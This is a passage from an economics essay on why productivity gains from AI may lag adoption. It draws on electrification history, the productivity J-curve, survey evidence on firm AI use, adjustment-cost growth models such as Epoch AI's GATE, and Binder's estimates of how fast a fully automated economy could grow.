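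Economists have also argued about whether electricity is a useful guide to computers. Jack Triplett objected in 1998 that the price of computing had fallen much faster than the price of electricity had. David replied with Daniel Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, close to electricity's long-run decline of 7.0% a year. He thought gains in chip speed overstated the improvement for users because new software absorbed much of the extra computing power.

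Triplett's objection applies more strongly to AI, since the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen much faster than either price. But David's second reply does not depend on prices. He argued that the speed of the change depends on how hard it is to alter everything around the new technology, and cheaper electricity did not by itself change factory layouts.

David also notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread to more than half of production. A simple case shows why. Let *s* be the share of production that uses the technology and *g* the fraction of costs that it saves, so that average cost is 1 − *gs*. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, *s* rises fastest at 50%. But each later switch takes a slightly bigger percentage off an average that earlier switches have already lowered. Productivity growth therefore peaks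 at

s = (1 − √(1 − g))/g

The peak comes at 54% adoption if the technology saves a quarter of costs, and at 59% if it saves half. These figures don't show when the peak will come or whether adoption will get that far. David warned against using the curve for electric motors to predict the path of computers. He also stressed that firms can waste years on methods they later abandon.

Personal computers illustrate his point. In the 1980s, many firms placed them beside their mainframes and used them as little more than screens for the older machines, much as factories using group drive had added motors but kept their shafts and belts. Staff could produce better-looking letters and reports, but the work of the office often stayed organised as before, and someone also had to maintain the computers, install programs and help confused colleagues.

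### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that such a gap is normal in the early years of a general-purpose technology. Firms use workers and equipment to build assets that statisticians do not count, so measured productivity at first understates the true figure. When the assets start to raise output, measured productivity overstates it. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

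Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of goods a year. In year 1, it moves 10 of them from production to redesigning the work. In year 2, those 10 return to production, and the redesign lets the 100 workers together make 11 extra units before it goes out of date. The firm gave up 10 units of output to create an asset that yielded 11, a return of 10%.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
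|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 111 |
| Unmeasured assets built | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services from unmeasured assets | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Measured productivity (goods ÷ workers) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Productivity with everything counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 23%. When all inputs and outputs are counted, productivity stays constant, because the firm produces 100 units of goods and assets from 100 units of input in year 1 and 111 from 111 in year 2. If the redesign lasted ten years, the rise in measured productivity would be smaller in any one year but would last longer.

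Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* gives the size of the error for a whole economy. For one type of capital, it is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Both growth rates on the left are for total factor productivity. *I* is the amount of visible investment in the new technology, *z* is its price and *Y* is measured output, so *zI/Y* is the share of output that firms visibly invest in the technology. λ is the value of a unit of the technology once it works, including the unmeasured assets around it. If λ/z is 3, each dollar of computers comes with two dollars of training, redesign and similar work. *g_I* is the growth rate of the investment, and *g_K* is the growth rate of the total capital stock. When there are several types of capital, economists add up one such term for each.

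Suppose λ/z is 3, firms visibly invest 1% of output in the technology, this investment grows by 40% a year and the capital stock grows by 3%. Measured productivity growth is then too low by 2 × 1% × 37%, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the investment later reaches 4% of output and starts to shrink by 5% a year, measured growth is too high by about 0.6 points. The error disappears when investment grows at the same rate as capital, because statisticians then miss output and inputs in the same proportion. Even large hidden investment therefore does not distort measured productivity growth if it has been steady for a long time.

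The ratio λ/z is closely related to Tobin's q. The standard model attributes any excess over 1 to adjustment costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the excess to intangible assets, but their method cannot fully separate that part from adjustment costs, which they describe as a kind of intangible investment.

### How much hidden capital computers needed

To estimate λ/z, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the market value of American companies with the assets on their books. If a dollar of some asset is associated with more than a dollar of market value, they infer that the company also owns assets missing from its books. In the 2018 draft, a dollar of ordinary assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value. A dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on which other differences between companies they controlled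 for.

The figure for computers may be much higher. In 2002, Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computers was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, which suggests almost $11 of hidden assets. The standard error was about $4, so the data are consistent with a market value of roughly $4 to $20 per dollar of computers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level when intangibles linked to software and computer hardware were included. If a gap of that size opened evenly over 30 years, it would lower measured growth by about half a point a year, which is large relative to average total factor productivity growth of about 0.9%. In their draft, the effect was larger for software than for hardware. Research and development should now cause little error because companies have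 invested in it steadily for decades.

These estimates are reliable only if investors value companies correctly and computers cause the extra value. But well-run companies may buy more computers, and a company with little competition can have a high market value without having built any intangible capital. Swings in share prices also distort these estimates, as they do estimates of adjustment costs. With the same method, a bubble in technology shares during an AI boom would look like a huge stock of intangible capital.

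In the draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could explain why annual GDP growth had slowed by 0.55 points. For it to do so, unmeasured investment would have had to equal $107 billion a year. Companies were visibly investing $26 billion to $39 billion a year in AI, so each dollar would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment. The researchers thought this possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. Even for later years, $107 billion a year is too low, because a constant amount would lower measured growth only in the year it began. To keep growth 0.55 points lower, unmeasured investment would have to rise by another 0.55% of GDP every year.

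### What firms already know

Firms can also be slow to adopt a new technology because they are good at using the old one. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe built this idea into a model of American manufacturing in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007). In the model, a new plant has the latest technology but little experience, and becomes more productive as its staff learn. Older plants have worse technology but years of accumulated know-how. Atkeson and Kehoe set the speed of learning using data on how real plants grow and age.

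Suppose an old plant produces 100 units a year. A new plant would produce 80 in its first year and 10 more in each later year, up to 130. The owner who switches produces 20 fewer units in the first year and 10 fewer in the second, and catches up in total output only after five years. If the old plant had less experience and produced only 85 units a year, the owner would catch up after two years.

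Atkeson and Kehoe's model reproduced the main features of the slow transition after electrification, including the long wait for faster productivity growth. But they found that other technological revolutions would be equally slow only if firms had already built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology. A steelmaker with a century of experience fits that condition much better than a company that makes a new kind of product. This suggests that AI-driven change will start quickly in new firms and industries and more slowly in established plants, unless AI can shorten the learning.

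### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson, is the closest test of the J-curve for AI. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data from manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They studied industrial uses of AI, such as inspecting products or predicting machine failures, and the results mostly predate generative AI.

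Manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. These changes fit the idea that they were changing how they produced goods, since half-finished goods pile up when one stage speeds up before the next is ready.

Losses were largest at older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking output against targets. Adopting AI thus seems to have destroyed some of the intangible capital these plants already had. Losses were smaller at firms with a growth strategy and at plants that could learn from other plants in the same firm.

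McElheran and colleagues found that firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, which is the rising part of the curve. However, they measured this growth only among firms that survived. If AI projects helped put some other adopters out of business, the average return to adopting was lower than the survivors' growth suggests. Early adopters may also have differed from later ones in ways the data do not capture.

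The size of the initial loss is very uncertain. According to a summary from MIT's business school, productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points in a simple comparison, and by as much as 60 points after a correction for the fact that firms expecting to gain are more likely to adopt. A 60-point fall would ruin most manufacturers, so it cannot describe the typical adopter. The study is better evidence that short-run losses occur, and of where they occur, than of their size.

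### Access, use and reorganisation

Surveys of AI adoption often combine access, use and reorganisation. A firm has access to AI once it pays for a tool or its staff can open one. It uses AI when people do real work with it, and it reorganises when it changes who does what, in which order and with which equipment. When factories electrified, replacing the steam engine counted as use, and moving the machines counted as reorganisation.

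Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the share of businesses that report using AI. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes in the autumn of 2025. It then began to ask about AI in any business function, and the share was about 18% by the start of 2026. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees. The share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, when it was above half among large firms. These figures do not measure how much a firm uses AI, and a firm may answer yes because one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot.

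For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

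The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what they achieved in those hours, their total output would rise by less than 4%. At this level of use, productivity could stay flat without any hidden investment, because people do most of their work as before.

Experiments on single tasks have found much larger gains. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which call-centre staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished a task 56% faster. These studies tested tools from 2023 or earlier, which were far weaker than those on sale in late 2026. But a faster task raises the firm's output only if the task was limiting that output or if the employee does something useful with the time saved. The same paper cites a McKinsey survey, mainly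 of large companies, in which many respondents had cut costs in some departments but about 80% saw no tangible effect on company-wide profits.

Danish records give a similar result for employees. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of 25,000 workers to official data on their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average. Their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed, and the data rule out average effects of more than 1 or 2%. Pay is an imperfect measure of productivity, though, because an employer can keep the whole benefit for years.

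European firms have done better in at least one study. In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used a survey of more than 12,000 firms to estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%. They found no sign of job losses in the short run. The productivity gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms, and were greater for those that also spent more on training, software and data.

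The European result seems to conflict with the early losses among American manufacturers, possibly because a services firm can add AI to its existing software at little cost, while a factory may have to interrupt production. The European firms also adopted AI later, when the tools were better. Both results suggest that complementary spending is important, although firms that train their staff well may also be better managed in other ways.

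A 4% productivity gain that spreads through the economy over ten years adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth during that decade and nothing afterward. Baily and colleagues compare such a gain to the light bulb, which made work easier in almost every building but stopped adding to growth once nearly everyone had one. Electric motors added to growth for longer because manufacturers kept finding new ways to use them. Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles the electric motor in this respect and may also speed up research, but they note that it would have to outweigh the fading contribution of earlier computing before total growth could rise.

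### How the J-curve could fail

Believers in the J-curve can use it to excuse any disappointing result, even when the technology doesn't work. They can take falling productivity as a sign that firms are investing, rising productivity as a sign that the investment has paid off, and flat productivity as a possible sign that the two effects cancel. In 2000 David described three main rival explanations for the computer paradox, all of which can fit the same aggregate figures: statisticians had missed much of the benefit, enthusiasts had oversold the technology, or the transition was slower than people expected.

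More detailed data could help show whether hidden investment explains a shortfall in productivity growth. The J-curve requires people to spend time on redesign and training. For this unmeasured work to hide one percentage point of productivity growth every year for five years, it would have to grow by about 1% of output each year and reach 5% of output by the end. In the United States, 5% of output is roughly $1.5 trillion a year, about twice what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest in 2026. It is also equivalent to every worker spending two hours of a 40-hour week on redesign and training. An effort of that size should show up in company payrolls and surveys of working time. If these showed workers spending only a few minutes a week on it, hidden investment could not explain a large shortfall.

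Firms that spend most on reorganisation should have the deepest early losses in measured productivity, then overtake similar firms after the spending slows. To test this fairly, researchers would have to follow every firm that started using AI in a given year, including those that closed or abandoned it. If the heavy spenders never caught up, or if productivity fell just as much in firms that had changed nothing, the intangible capital explanation would be wrong for AI.

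A researcher would need to set a deadline in advance for productivity to rise, and electrification shows how easily one could choose it badly. In 1919, 36 years after the first factory motor, about half of manufacturing's power was electric and output per unit of capital was still at its lowest level in four decades. An economist who had started counting when firms bought their first motors would have declared electricity a failure just before productivity surged. It is better to start counting when firms begin to change their buildings and working methods, but few official surveys of AI cover those changes yet.

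## Growth models that put adjustment costs on AI investment

The frictions described so far affect one another. A shortage of chips slows automation, which leaves less output to spend on chips. Epoch AI built a model of the world economy called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) to study the combined effect (*GATE*, 2025). The model has adjustment costs for ordinary capital and much steeper ones for AI chips, but growth still becomes extremely fast.

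### The loop from investment to output

In GATE, people consume part of the world's output and invest the rest in AI or in ordinary capital, such as factories. AI investment buys chips and funds research that improves both chips and software. Hardware improvements only affect newly bought chips, while better software makes existing chips more useful too. The model multiplies the compute stock by software efficiency to get "effective compute", so doubling either one has the same effect.

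Developers use effective compute to train and run AI systems. More training raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and using more compute to run the systems adds digital workers to those tasks. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, some of which pays for further AI investment.

Under the model's default settings, AI can do about 10% of tasks at the start. This share begins to rise when the largest training run reaches about 10^30.5 operations, adjusted for better software, and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Between those points, each tenfold increase in operations automates roughly another 15% of tasks. The 10^36.5 figure comes from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who drew on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Epoch AI calls the figure highly uncertain in the model's documentation and considers values from 10^33 to 10^41.

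An imaginary planner makes all the decisions. The planner knows in advance how AI will develop and chooses investment to give a typical household the best consumption over time.

### What faster investment costs in GATE

For ordinary capital, GATE uses the quadratic formula from the standard *q* model, with *a* set to 1. For compute, the yearly cost is

cost ÷ value of the stock = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1)/(χa)

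Here *x* is the computing capacity added in a year, as a share of the existing stock, and the stock's value is what the same capacity would cost at ordinary prices. The timescale *a* is 2 years and the exponent χ is 4. If χ were 2, the formula would be the quadratic one.

| Capital added in a year, share of existing stock | Cost for ordinary capital, multiple of the stock's value | Cost for compute, multiple of the stock's value | Cost of the last unit of compute, multiple of its ordinary price |
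|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.69 | 4.1 |
| 37% | 0.43 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 | 27 |

In GATE, if companies spend the value of the compute stock in a year, they add only about 37% to it. To add 100%, they have to spend ten times its value. These additions are before depreciation, which is 30% a year for compute, so companies have to spend 69% of the stock's value every year to keep it constant.

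In the quadratic case, 73% of spending becomes capital and 27% is lost when spending equals the value of the capital stock and the timescale is one year. The documentation wrongly puts this loss at around 70%, so someone may have confused the share lost with the share kept.

Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on VerWey's finding that chip plants take about two years to build. But in GATE, as in the standard adjustment-cost model, a planner who pays enough can avoid the delay altogether. The exponent has even less evidence behind it. No one had measured the curve, so Epoch AI chose a range of 3 to 5 on the grounds that the chip supply chain is hard to expand.

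Recent construction suggests that GATE's default curve is too steep, at least for now. The IEA found that AI data centre capacity more than tripled in 18 months, a continuous growth rate of at least 73% a year. Under GATE's formula, new compute bought at that speed would cost on average about six times its ordinary price, or eleven times if owners also had to replace 30% of the stock each year. An advanced data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so if the formula were right, the ordinary price would be only $4 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt. On-site gas generators alone can cost about $4 billion for a one-gigawatt site.

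Some of the price of a chip reflects scarcity, and memory prices rose tenfold, so the actual premium is not zero. But the IEA's figure is for electrical capacity, and computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more with the same power. Applied to computing capacity, the formula would imply an even larger premium. A steep curve might still fit later years, when AI companies can no longer draw on suppliers much larger than themselves.

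GATE's starting values also imply very high adjustment costs. The compute stock can perform 10^28 operations a year, and a dollar buys hardware that performs 10^18 a year, so the stock is worth about $10 billion. Initial spending on compute is $200 billion a year. Under the formula, this buys capacity worth only $13 billion at ordinary prices, and adjustment costs account for the other 94% of the spending.

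The stock is so small because Epoch AI counted only about a tenth of the AI hardware that other researchers estimated, reasoning that developers could not use all of it. If the stock were worth $100 billion, the same spending would add 52% to it. If it were worth $300 billion, which matches the higher of two estimates Epoch AI cites, the spending would add 29%, slightly less than the stock loses to depreciation.

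### Very fast growth despite the costs

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world output grows by 23% in 2027 under the model's default settings. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50% to 70% of them.

The planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, or about 24% of world output. That is about 66 times the $380 billion that the five largest American technology companies spent on all capital investment that year, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

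Epoch AI added three optional features that make the model more cautious:

- Investors in research capture only part of its benefits, so they do less of it.
- Investors are unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do.
- People whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

Potlogea and Ho ran the model with all three features, assuming that investors saw a 50% chance of AI never getting beyond 30% of tasks. World growth was then 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies, and still passed 30% around full automation. The first feature alone barely changed initial AI investment. With investor uncertainty as well, it fell from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still more than $16 trillion.

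The uncertainty feature is milder than it sounds. Investors invest less while they are in doubt, but the most optimistic possibility they consider always turns out to be true, so AI never stops at 30% of tasks.

### Why steep costs did not slow the model

GATE's costs are high relative to the compute stock, but the stock starts out tiny relative to the world economy. Doubling a stock worth $10 billion costs $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of world output. Doubling it once it was worth $1 trillion would cost $10 trillion, but by then AI would already be raising output, and each dollar would buy more computing.

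Software improvements incur no adjustment cost because they benefit every installed chip without new factories. Software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year and can increase up to 10,000-fold.

The reward for automation is also huge. Potlogea and Ho note that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that. A planner who is sure of this outcome will pay almost any price to make it happen sooner. At the starting values, spending $25 trillion on compute instead of $200 billion costs 125 times as much and buys about four times as much new capacity.

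Ordinary capital hardly has to grow in the early years of GATE. The model starts with $450 trillion of it and $110 trillion of yearly output. If the planner invested 40% of output in ordinary capital, the stock would grow by only about 3% a year after depreciation. With 3% more capital, output can still rise by 23% if the combined workforce of people and AI grows by about 35%.

A simple calculation shows how automation could have such a large effect. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for every task it can do, and people move to the remaining tasks. With GATE's default settings, raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 30% then increases output by about 51%, with no new ordinary capital. If this took two years, growth would average 23% a year.

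This is plausible for some office work, but not for physical work such as unloading a lorry. In GATE, AI needs only computing power to take over physical tasks, but in reality it would also need robots. Adjustment costs on chips therefore capture only part of what could delay an industrial transformation, and probably the smaller part.

### What Epoch AI concedes and a reviewer questioned

Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and use the model for general lessons, not forecasts. They accept that it leaves out robotics, the slow spread of technology through the economy and the market power of large firms. They also note omitted factors that could make growth faster, such as progress in technologies other than AI. Their main conclusion is that economists should not be confident either that AI will cause explosive growth or that it won't.

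They can't fully explain why actual investment is so far below the model's $25 trillion. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but also say that investors may see important mistakes in the model. The second explanation seems stronger, because real investors cannot buy a working chip plant overnight, recover their money easily if demand is lower than expected, or be sure that AI will ever do most tasks.

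The model is also less reliable at some settings. Epoch AI warns that the program that searches for the planner's best choices can make errors, and that predictions near or after full automation are likely to be poor. Epoch AI's list of the most important settings includes the computing needed for full automation and the returns to research, but no adjustment cost.

Epoch AI received comments from several economists and published a detailed review by one of them, Ben Golub, on its website. Golub praises the model and recommends publication, but calls some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He asks Epoch AI to explain why it chose its formula for ordinary capital.

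Golub's larger concern is that GATE fixes how well human and AI labour substitute for each other. An AI system that first helps experienced staff might later manage or replace them, and he thinks the model's predictions could change considerably if this relationship evolved. He also objects to the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. Users can start or stop a copy of an AI system at any time, so the economy instead accumulates algorithms and the hardware that runs them. This view keeps attention on the physical assets that are slow to build.

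Another limitation is that the model has a planner choose investment. Golub suggests adding taxes, subsidies and other reasons why private investment might differ from the planner's choice. For example, companies competing for a monopoly might spend too much on AI research, and none of them would bear all the losses if the technology caused a disaster.

### Delays without rising prices

Erdil and Besiroglu used a simpler model, in which people save a fixed share of output, and AI workers and ordinary capital each grow in proportion to what people invest in them. Growth exceeds 30% a year if building an AI worker costs less than

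$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 20%, this gives the $15,000 mentioned earlier.

Their finding that delays reduce growth only slightly comes from replacing current investment with an average of past investment in which recent spending counts most. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the speed of growth. If growth would be *r* without delays, and the average delay is *m* years, then steady growth *g* satisfies

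g(1 + gm) = r

when depreciation is negligible and the delay affects both kinds of capital.

| Growth without delays | Average delay of 1 year | Average delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 24% | 21% |
| 100% | 62% | 50% |

A two-year delay would therefore reduce an economy's growth substantially, from 30% to 21%. Growth would return to 30% if people saved 32% of output instead of 20%, or if the cost of an AI worker fell by about half. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the price of computing hardware halves roughly every two and a half years, so this delay would postpone explosive growth by about that long.

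The result depends on hardware continuing to get cheaper while demand for it rises sharply, because the model ignores the effect of demand on price. GATE includes this effect, but higher prices do little to stop growth because its planner can invest a quarter of the world's output in AI.

### Booms that depend on high share prices

In a market economy, somebody has to be willing to finance such investment. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, asks whether high share prices could make it happen. Ricardo Caballero, who also co-wrote the 1995 study of investment at American factories, uses a version of the *q* model in which

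growth of capital = ψ ln(q) − depreciation

A high ψ means low adjustment costs. When *q* is close to 1, ψ is about the same as 1/*a* in the standard model.

In Caballero's model, AI capital does the work of labour, so for a while the return on capital stops falling as the stock grows. More income goes to owners of capital, who save a larger share as they become richer. Their saving lowers the return that investors require, so the economy can sustain a larger capital stock. It can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital.

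The original version, from January 2026, describes a rational boom. Investors expect the economy to reach the high level, so they bid up share prices. Firms respond by investing more, and the extra capital eventually justifies the prices. But if investors lose confidence partway, prices fall, firms stop investing, and the economy returns to the low level. The loss of confidence is then self-fulfilling, even if the technology is as good as before.

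This can happen only if adjustment costs are neither too low nor too high. If they are very low, firms add capital so easily that *q* stays close to its normal level, and share prices don't rise enough to drive the boom. If they are very high, even replacing worn-out capital requires an implausibly high *q*. With depreciation of 5% and ψ of 0.07, for example, *q* has to be about 2 to keep the capital stock from shrinking.

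Caballero sees no particular reason why AI investment would fall outside the intermediate range, but he does not estimate where it lies. In the January version's illustration, he set ψ at 3, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.3. With *q* at 1.5, capital would grow by 117% a year. In the July revision, he set ψ at 0.4, which corresponds to an *a* of about 2.5, and capital would grow by only 11% a year at the same *q*. Measured adjustment costs vary widely enough to include both values.

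Caballero's July revision also changes the argument. Rational investors who start at the low level now stay there, and only a temporary mistake can move the economy to the high one. When investors wrongly expect AI capital to earn an extra return, share prices rise and firms build more of it. If firms have installed enough by the time investors discover the mistake, share prices fall but the economy keeps growing towards the high level. Otherwise, the boom collapses.

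In Caballero's numerical example, firms need to increase the capital stock by about 11% to pass the point of no return. Investors initially expect an extra return of 5% a year. The boom succeeds when this belief takes 20 years to fade by half and fails when it takes one year. Construction lags, which Caballero leaves out, would make success harder, because investors could lose faith before the first new plants opened.

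The type of capital also matters, because depreciation rates differ. Caballero assumes 5% annual depreciation, so half of what firms build remains after 14 years. GATE assumes 30% for compute, which leaves half after little more than two years. If an AI boom ended suddenly, the power lines and buildings might stay useful for decades, but most of the chips would soon need replacing.

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from companies' current investment. They calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the spending projected through 2027, and warn that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy if expected profits don't grow to match. Their approach avoids GATE's problem of predicting far more investment than anyone observes, but it relies on what companies expect, and those expectations may be wrong.

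### Chips that adjust faster than factories

*The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) treats AI hardware and conventional capital as separate assets with different lifespans. In this model, AI capacity raises productivity and produces digital services at little extra cost. Rice set the model's values to match advanced economies and found that AI capacity closes half the gap to its normal level in about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

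With a half-life of seven quarters, AI capacity closes about a third of the remaining gap each year. This is near the top of the range that Roberts reported for firms responding to changes in output and sales. The half-life describes a return to normal after a disturbance, so it does not mean that companies could multiply their capacity several times over at that pace.

Fast depreciation helps explain the difference, because an excess of chips soon disappears once owners stop replacing them. It also makes AI investment volatile. Suppose companies own chips worth 100, lose 30 a year to depreciation and buy 33 more. If they cut purchases by 9%, to 30, the stock stops growing, though after a year it is only about 3% smaller than it would have been.

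Rice's results are sensitive to how long hardware lasts. If quarterly depreciation fell by two percentage points, people would benefit as much as from a 0.36% rise in consumption. A tax of the same size on compute would reduce the long-run stock of AI capacity by about a fifth.

One estimate of chip profits supports the idea that AI hardware ages quickly. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Brightman calculated that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. He concluded that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. A shortage of computing power would lengthen that life.

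### How the assumptions drive the results

The growth models differ less in how they treat frictions than in who pays for investment and what those people believe.

| Model | Saving | Investors' expectations | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, default settings | A planner chooses, and puts about 24% of output into AI at first | Correct from the start | A growing share of tasks, and eventually all of them |
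| Erdil and Besiroglu | A fixed share of output, such as 20% | No effect on investment | The work of an average worker, from the start |
| Caballero, January | Workers save nothing, and owners save more as they get richer | Optimism that comes true if confidence lasts | The work of labour, up to a fixed capacity |
| Caballero, July | Workers save nothing, and owners save more as they get richer | An extra return that never arrives | The work of labour, up to a fixed capacity |

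Under GATE's cost formula, the saving rate strongly affects how large the compute stock can grow. Suppose chip prices stay constant and the world spends 1% of its present output, or $1.1 trillion a year, on compute. The stock then stops growing at about $1.6 trillion, because replacing worn-out chips takes the entire budget. If the world spends 24% of output, the stock stops growing at about $38 trillion. The frictions are the same in both cases, so assuming that society will devote a quarter of its output to AI removes much of their effect from a forecast.

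GATE's planner invests trillions before AI can do most tasks because it knows that AI eventually will. Companies have to convince lenders and shareholders first, and may not be able to until they can show that AI works in each industry. Much of the slow work of building would then start later than in GATE, even if adjustment costs were lower than Epoch AI assumed.

Automation of physical work is the hardest part to judge. Erdil and Besiroglu treat an AI system as a complete substitute for an average worker, and Caballero lets AI capital substitute for labour without distinguishing office jobs from manual ones. This simplification would matter little if robots were as easy to add as computing. But if the supply of parts such as precision reducers continued to limit robots, output of software and office services could rise quickly while factories and building sites changed much more slowly.

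## How fast a fully automated economy could rebuild itself

Robots that could do all physical work would still have to be built in factories, which need steel, concrete and machine tools from other factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving uses official American data to calculate how fast this whole chain of production could reproduce itself. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using today's methods could double its physical output about once a year. The United States would need several years to reach that pace, because it now makes relatively few of the goods used to make other goods.

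### A two-good economy

An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how many cents' worth of electricity smelters use for each dollar of aluminium they produce. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

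The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all output beyond upkeep in its own expansion. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. Take an economy that makes only steel and machines:

| What one machine can make in a year | Steel it uses up |
|---|---|
| 1 new machine | 2 tonnes |
| 6 tonnes of steel | None |

Suppose this economy has 100 machines and 5 wear out each year. It grows fastest with 25 machines making steel and 75 making machines. The 25 produce 150 tonnes of steel, exactly what the other 75 need to build 75 new machines. After replacing the 5 that wore out, the economy has 70 more machines, so its von Neumann rate is 0.70 a year. If 40 machines made steel, the other 60 would build only 60 new machines, and half the steel would go unused. If only 10 made steel, they would produce enough for just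 30 new machines.

For an economy with many goods, the condition for steady growth at rate *g* is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists every industry's yearly output, *Ax* is the materials that industries use up, *Dx* is the capital that replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow. The von Neumann rate is the only value of *g* that balances the equation with every industry producing something. For machines in the example, the equation is 75 = 0 + 5 + 100*g*.

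A rate of 0.70 doubles the economy in about a year if new capital starts work immediately.

### The rate for American industry

Binder applied this method to the American tables for 2017, which he divided into 398 industries. He then replaced every worker with robots and computing.

| How long plants run | Growth if labour were free | Growth with robots and computing at expected cost | Growth at ten times that cost |
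|---|---|---|---|
| As long as they do today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. A coarser version with 71 industries gives slightly lower rates, such as 0.53 instead of 0.56 at today's operating hours. Data for other rich countries give similar results, so the finding is not specific to the United States.

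An economy that reinvests everything but keeps a capital-output ratio of 3 can grow by at most 28%. With robots and computing at their expected cost, a fully automated economy grows roughly two to four and a half times as fast. Much of the difference comes from a change in what the economy makes. At the maximum growth rate, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, while nobody builds houses or shops. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

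Replacing people is cheap in this calculation. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. If it worked almost continuously and its labour was worth $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For computing, he relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 people. Binder says the server would pay for itself in about a week, but at salaries of $70,000 these figures give about 17 days.

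Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so the true computing requirement could be far higher. In Binder's table, with plants running around the clock, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from about 10 months to 18, although he writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Replying to a reader as djbinder, he accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could be a strong drag on growth, but he expects them to fall quickly.

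### Ores, delays and consumption

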